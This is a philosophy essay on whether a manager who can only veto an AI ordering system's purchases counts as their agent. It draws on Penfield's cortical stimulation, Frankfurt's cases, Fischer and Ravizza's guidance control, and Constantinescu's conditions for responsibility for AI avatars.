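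Someone might object that the system is less like a brother and more like a notebook, which some philosophers count as part of its owner's mind. But even if a person's mind can extend into a notebook, it doesn't automatically follow that their will can extend into a machine. *Mental muscles and the extended will* discusses attempts to show that willpower can extend into the environment, and agrees with Fabio Paglieri that the earlier attempts failed. The system also differs from a notebook in that it places orders.

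### Movements from a stimulator

A movement can start in a person's brain without the person starting it. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on epilepsy patients in Montreal while they were awake. When he applied a weak electric current to the part of the cortex that controls movement, a patient's hand might move. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), Penfield recalled that patients told him he had moved the hand and they had not.

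The movements Penfield produced with an electric current came from the patient's own brain, but the current bypassed everything the patient wanted or valued. So the cause of a movement isn't a person's own just because it is in their head. Penfield also wrote that a patient might reach across with the other hand to oppose the movement. This was a crude veto, but it did not make the movement the patient's own.

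Patients' reports about a movement are not enough to settle the question, because people can also claim actions they did not perform. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (Constantinescu, 2025) describes an experiment in which people experienced a robot's body as their own. When the robot insulted someone in a participant's voice, without any input from the participant, people felt guilty and wanted to apologise.

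Suppose Penfield's stimulator has a warning light and a cancel button. The light comes on, and one second later the current raises the patient's hand unless he presses the button. There are several reasons he might not press it.

If he is looking at the ceiling and misses the light, his hand goes up just as it did without the button. If he sees the light and doesn't care, he has let his hand go up but has hardly raised it. But if he sees his daughter waving from behind a window and lets his hand go up in reply, he has used the stimulator to greet her.

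The button is the same each time, so it cannot by itself make him an agent with respect to the movement. That also depends on whether he notices what is about to happen and has a reason to allow it.

People can do things by keeping still. A man who stays in his seat while everyone around him stands for a national anthem may be protesting. In the same way, the patient can greet someone by doing nothing. But his greeting depends on the stimulator. If his daughter waves when the light is off, he can't wave back.

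### Black, Jones and the coasting driver

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, someone has power over another person's action but does not use it. Di Nucci compares this case with Frankfurt's later account of action in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*.

In Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiment, Black wants Jones to do something, which in Di Nucci's version is to kill Smith. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against the killing, Black will manipulate Jones's brain so that he decides to kill Smith and does it. But Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt used the case to argue that people can be morally responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise.

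The killing seems to be Jones's act, not Black's. Yet Black had more power than the shop manager, because he could both cause the outcome he wanted and prevent the one he didn't want. If having that power without using it did not make the act his, having only the power to prevent it should not either. A weaker Black could stop Jones but not make him do anything. If he watched and let Jones go ahead, we might blame him for the death, but Jones would still be the one who killed Smith.

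Replacing Jones with a machine would not necessarily give the weaker Black a larger role, even though an AI system may not be an agent as Jones is. Suppose an empty tram is rolling towards Smith, and Black could stop it but does not. Even though nobody else is acting, we would normally say that Black let Smith die, not that he ran him over.

Frankfurt's later work is more favourable to the veto. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he argued that a movement is a person's action if it is under the person's guidance as it happens, however it began. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car still moves under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene.

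On this account, the argument would not need Libet's work. If being ready to intervene is enough to guide an action, however it started, then the manager who watches each order, ready to cancel it, is guiding the shop's purchases.

Di Nucci notes in a footnote that, on the guidance account, Black seems to take part in the killing even when he does nothing, because he too was ready to intervene the whole time. Di Nucci's main argument is that the account also undermines Frankfurt's thought experiment. If Black had taken over Jones's brain, Jones would not have guided what happened and so would not have killed Smith. Calling Jones the killer would be like blaming a policeman's baton instead of the policeman. Jones could therefore have avoided killing Smith after all.

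A supporter of the guidance account could accept that Black takes part, since he was controlling the situation. They could also argue that guidance requires more than the power to stop something. Frankfurt describes it as a readiness to make adjustments that keep behaviour on course when something interferes with it. The coasting driver can steer around a fallen branch and carry on down the hill, whereas a train passenger with an emergency brake can only stop the train. The manager is like the passenger, because she cannot change 40 kettles to 20.

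On this reading, a veto is only one part of guidance. Di Nucci's list of what guidance allows includes regulating and adjusting behaviour as well as preventing and inhibiting it. Di Nucci does not specify how many of these powers a person needs, so both those who think a veto is enough for agency and those who don't can appeal to the account.

### Guidance control, regulative control and two-way powers

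John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use the word "guidance" differently in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In their example, Sally is learning to drive in a car with two sets of controls. She turns right, but if she had tried to go anywhere else, her instructor would have made the car turn right anyway. They say Sally has guidance control because the turn comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. She lacks regulative control, which also requires the power to make the car go somewhere else. They argue that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility.

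Suppose instead that the instructor has only a brake pedal. If he lets Sally turn right, he could have prevented the turn, but it still came from her. He has a little of what regulative control is supposed to add to guidance control, but he lacks guidance control itself. The shop manager is in the same position. This is almost the reverse of Jones's position, since Jones guided his act but could not have avoided it.

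Fischer and Ravizza hold that a process becomes a person's own partly through the person taking responsibility for it, but they were thinking of the processes that produce that person's own behaviour. Taking responsibility for someone else's behaviour does not usually make it one's own. Parents who take responsibility for a window their child broke, for example, have not broken it themselves. So the manager probably could not make the ordering system her own by resolving to take responsibility for whatever it orders.

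Other philosophers, including Helen Steward and Maria Alvarez, connect agency with two-way powers, which are powers either to do something or to refrain from doing it in the same circumstances. A person who can raise an arm can also refrain from raising it, whereas acid that touches limestone can only dissolve it. On this view, an agent is someone who can settle which of the two will happen. A review from the John Templeton Foundation (2020) starts from a similar thought, the ordinary belief that it is "up to us" what we decide and how we act.

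The shop's manager has a two-way power over cancelling, because she can press the button or refrain. When she sees an order on the screen, it is up to her whether it goes to the supplier, but she never decides what the shop orders. On a day when the system orders nothing, she cannot use her power.

A critic might say that this distinction makes no practical difference if the manager reads every order carefully. If she had to approve each order, we would readily say that she decided on the purchase, and an attentive manager would let through the same orders with a veto as with an approval. This seems right about the decision whether to buy the kettles. But approving an order does not make her the source of the proposal either. A minister who signs a regulation decides that it will become law, even if someone else thought of it and wrote every word.

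### Is a veto enough?

Frankfurt's idea of readiness to intervene is the best support for the view that a veto is enough. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* defends the underlying claim that control is what identifies agency. Neither philosopher was writing about people who supervise AI. Applying the view to them has a serious drawback, because the same view makes Black a participant in the killing and every passenger near an emergency brake a participant in driving the train. A defender could say, with Ikrar and Sophian, that agency comes in degrees and that the passenger has very little. But then we learn almost nothing from calling the manager an agent with respect to the kettles until we know how much agency she has.

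The opposite view follows naturally from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, on which an action is intentional because the agent's mental states and events cause it. The manager's intentions did not cause the order. *When History Overrides Intent* reaches a similar practical conclusion, that having the final choice is not enough for control. This view explains why Penfield's patients were right to disown their movements, but it has more trouble with the man who let the stimulator raise his hand to greet his daughter. His intention did not start the movement, but it explains why he let it happen.

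Di Nucci adds that being caused by the right mental states is not enough to make a movement an action. Suppose a man intends to smash a vase, and the thought makes him so nervous that his hands shake and he drops it. His intention caused the vase to break, but he did not smash it, because he had lost control of his hands. If control matters this much when a person starts a movement, a theory of action should also consider whether the person could have stopped it.

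Constantinescu takes a middle position. She discusses AI avatars that represent a particular person and act partly on their own, and gives four conditions under which the person is morally responsible for the outcome. The person must understand that the AI actively contributes to what the avatar does. The AI must be trained on the person's own data, and any other training data must be suitably aligned with it. The person must be able to veto an action while it is in progress, and using the avatar must increase the person's control over the outcome.

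The veto is only one of these conditions, and Constantinescu's version of it requires much more than a cancel button. The person must be able to decide, at the start and at certain later steps, how much to leave to the avatar, which requires continuous feedback between the two. Being able to decide this also restores some of the earlier goal-setting that the shop manager lacks.

Her conditions are about responsibility, and someone can be responsible for an action without being its agent. A dog's owner may be responsible when the dog bites a visitor, even though the owner did not bite anyone. Similarly, the Prindle Institute argues that people can be responsible for what a self-driving program does without being fully in control, but this does not show that they drove the car.

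The case of the patient with the cancel button suggests different conditions for agency. The person has to know what the system is about to do, have time to consider it, be able to stop it, and let it go ahead for a reason of their own. A manager who reads the system's order for kettles, remembers that the shop sold out of them last winter and lets the order go ahead has decided that the shop will get them, though the system chose them. If she was serving a customer when the minute for cancelling ran out, she didn't make that decision, even though she had the same veto.
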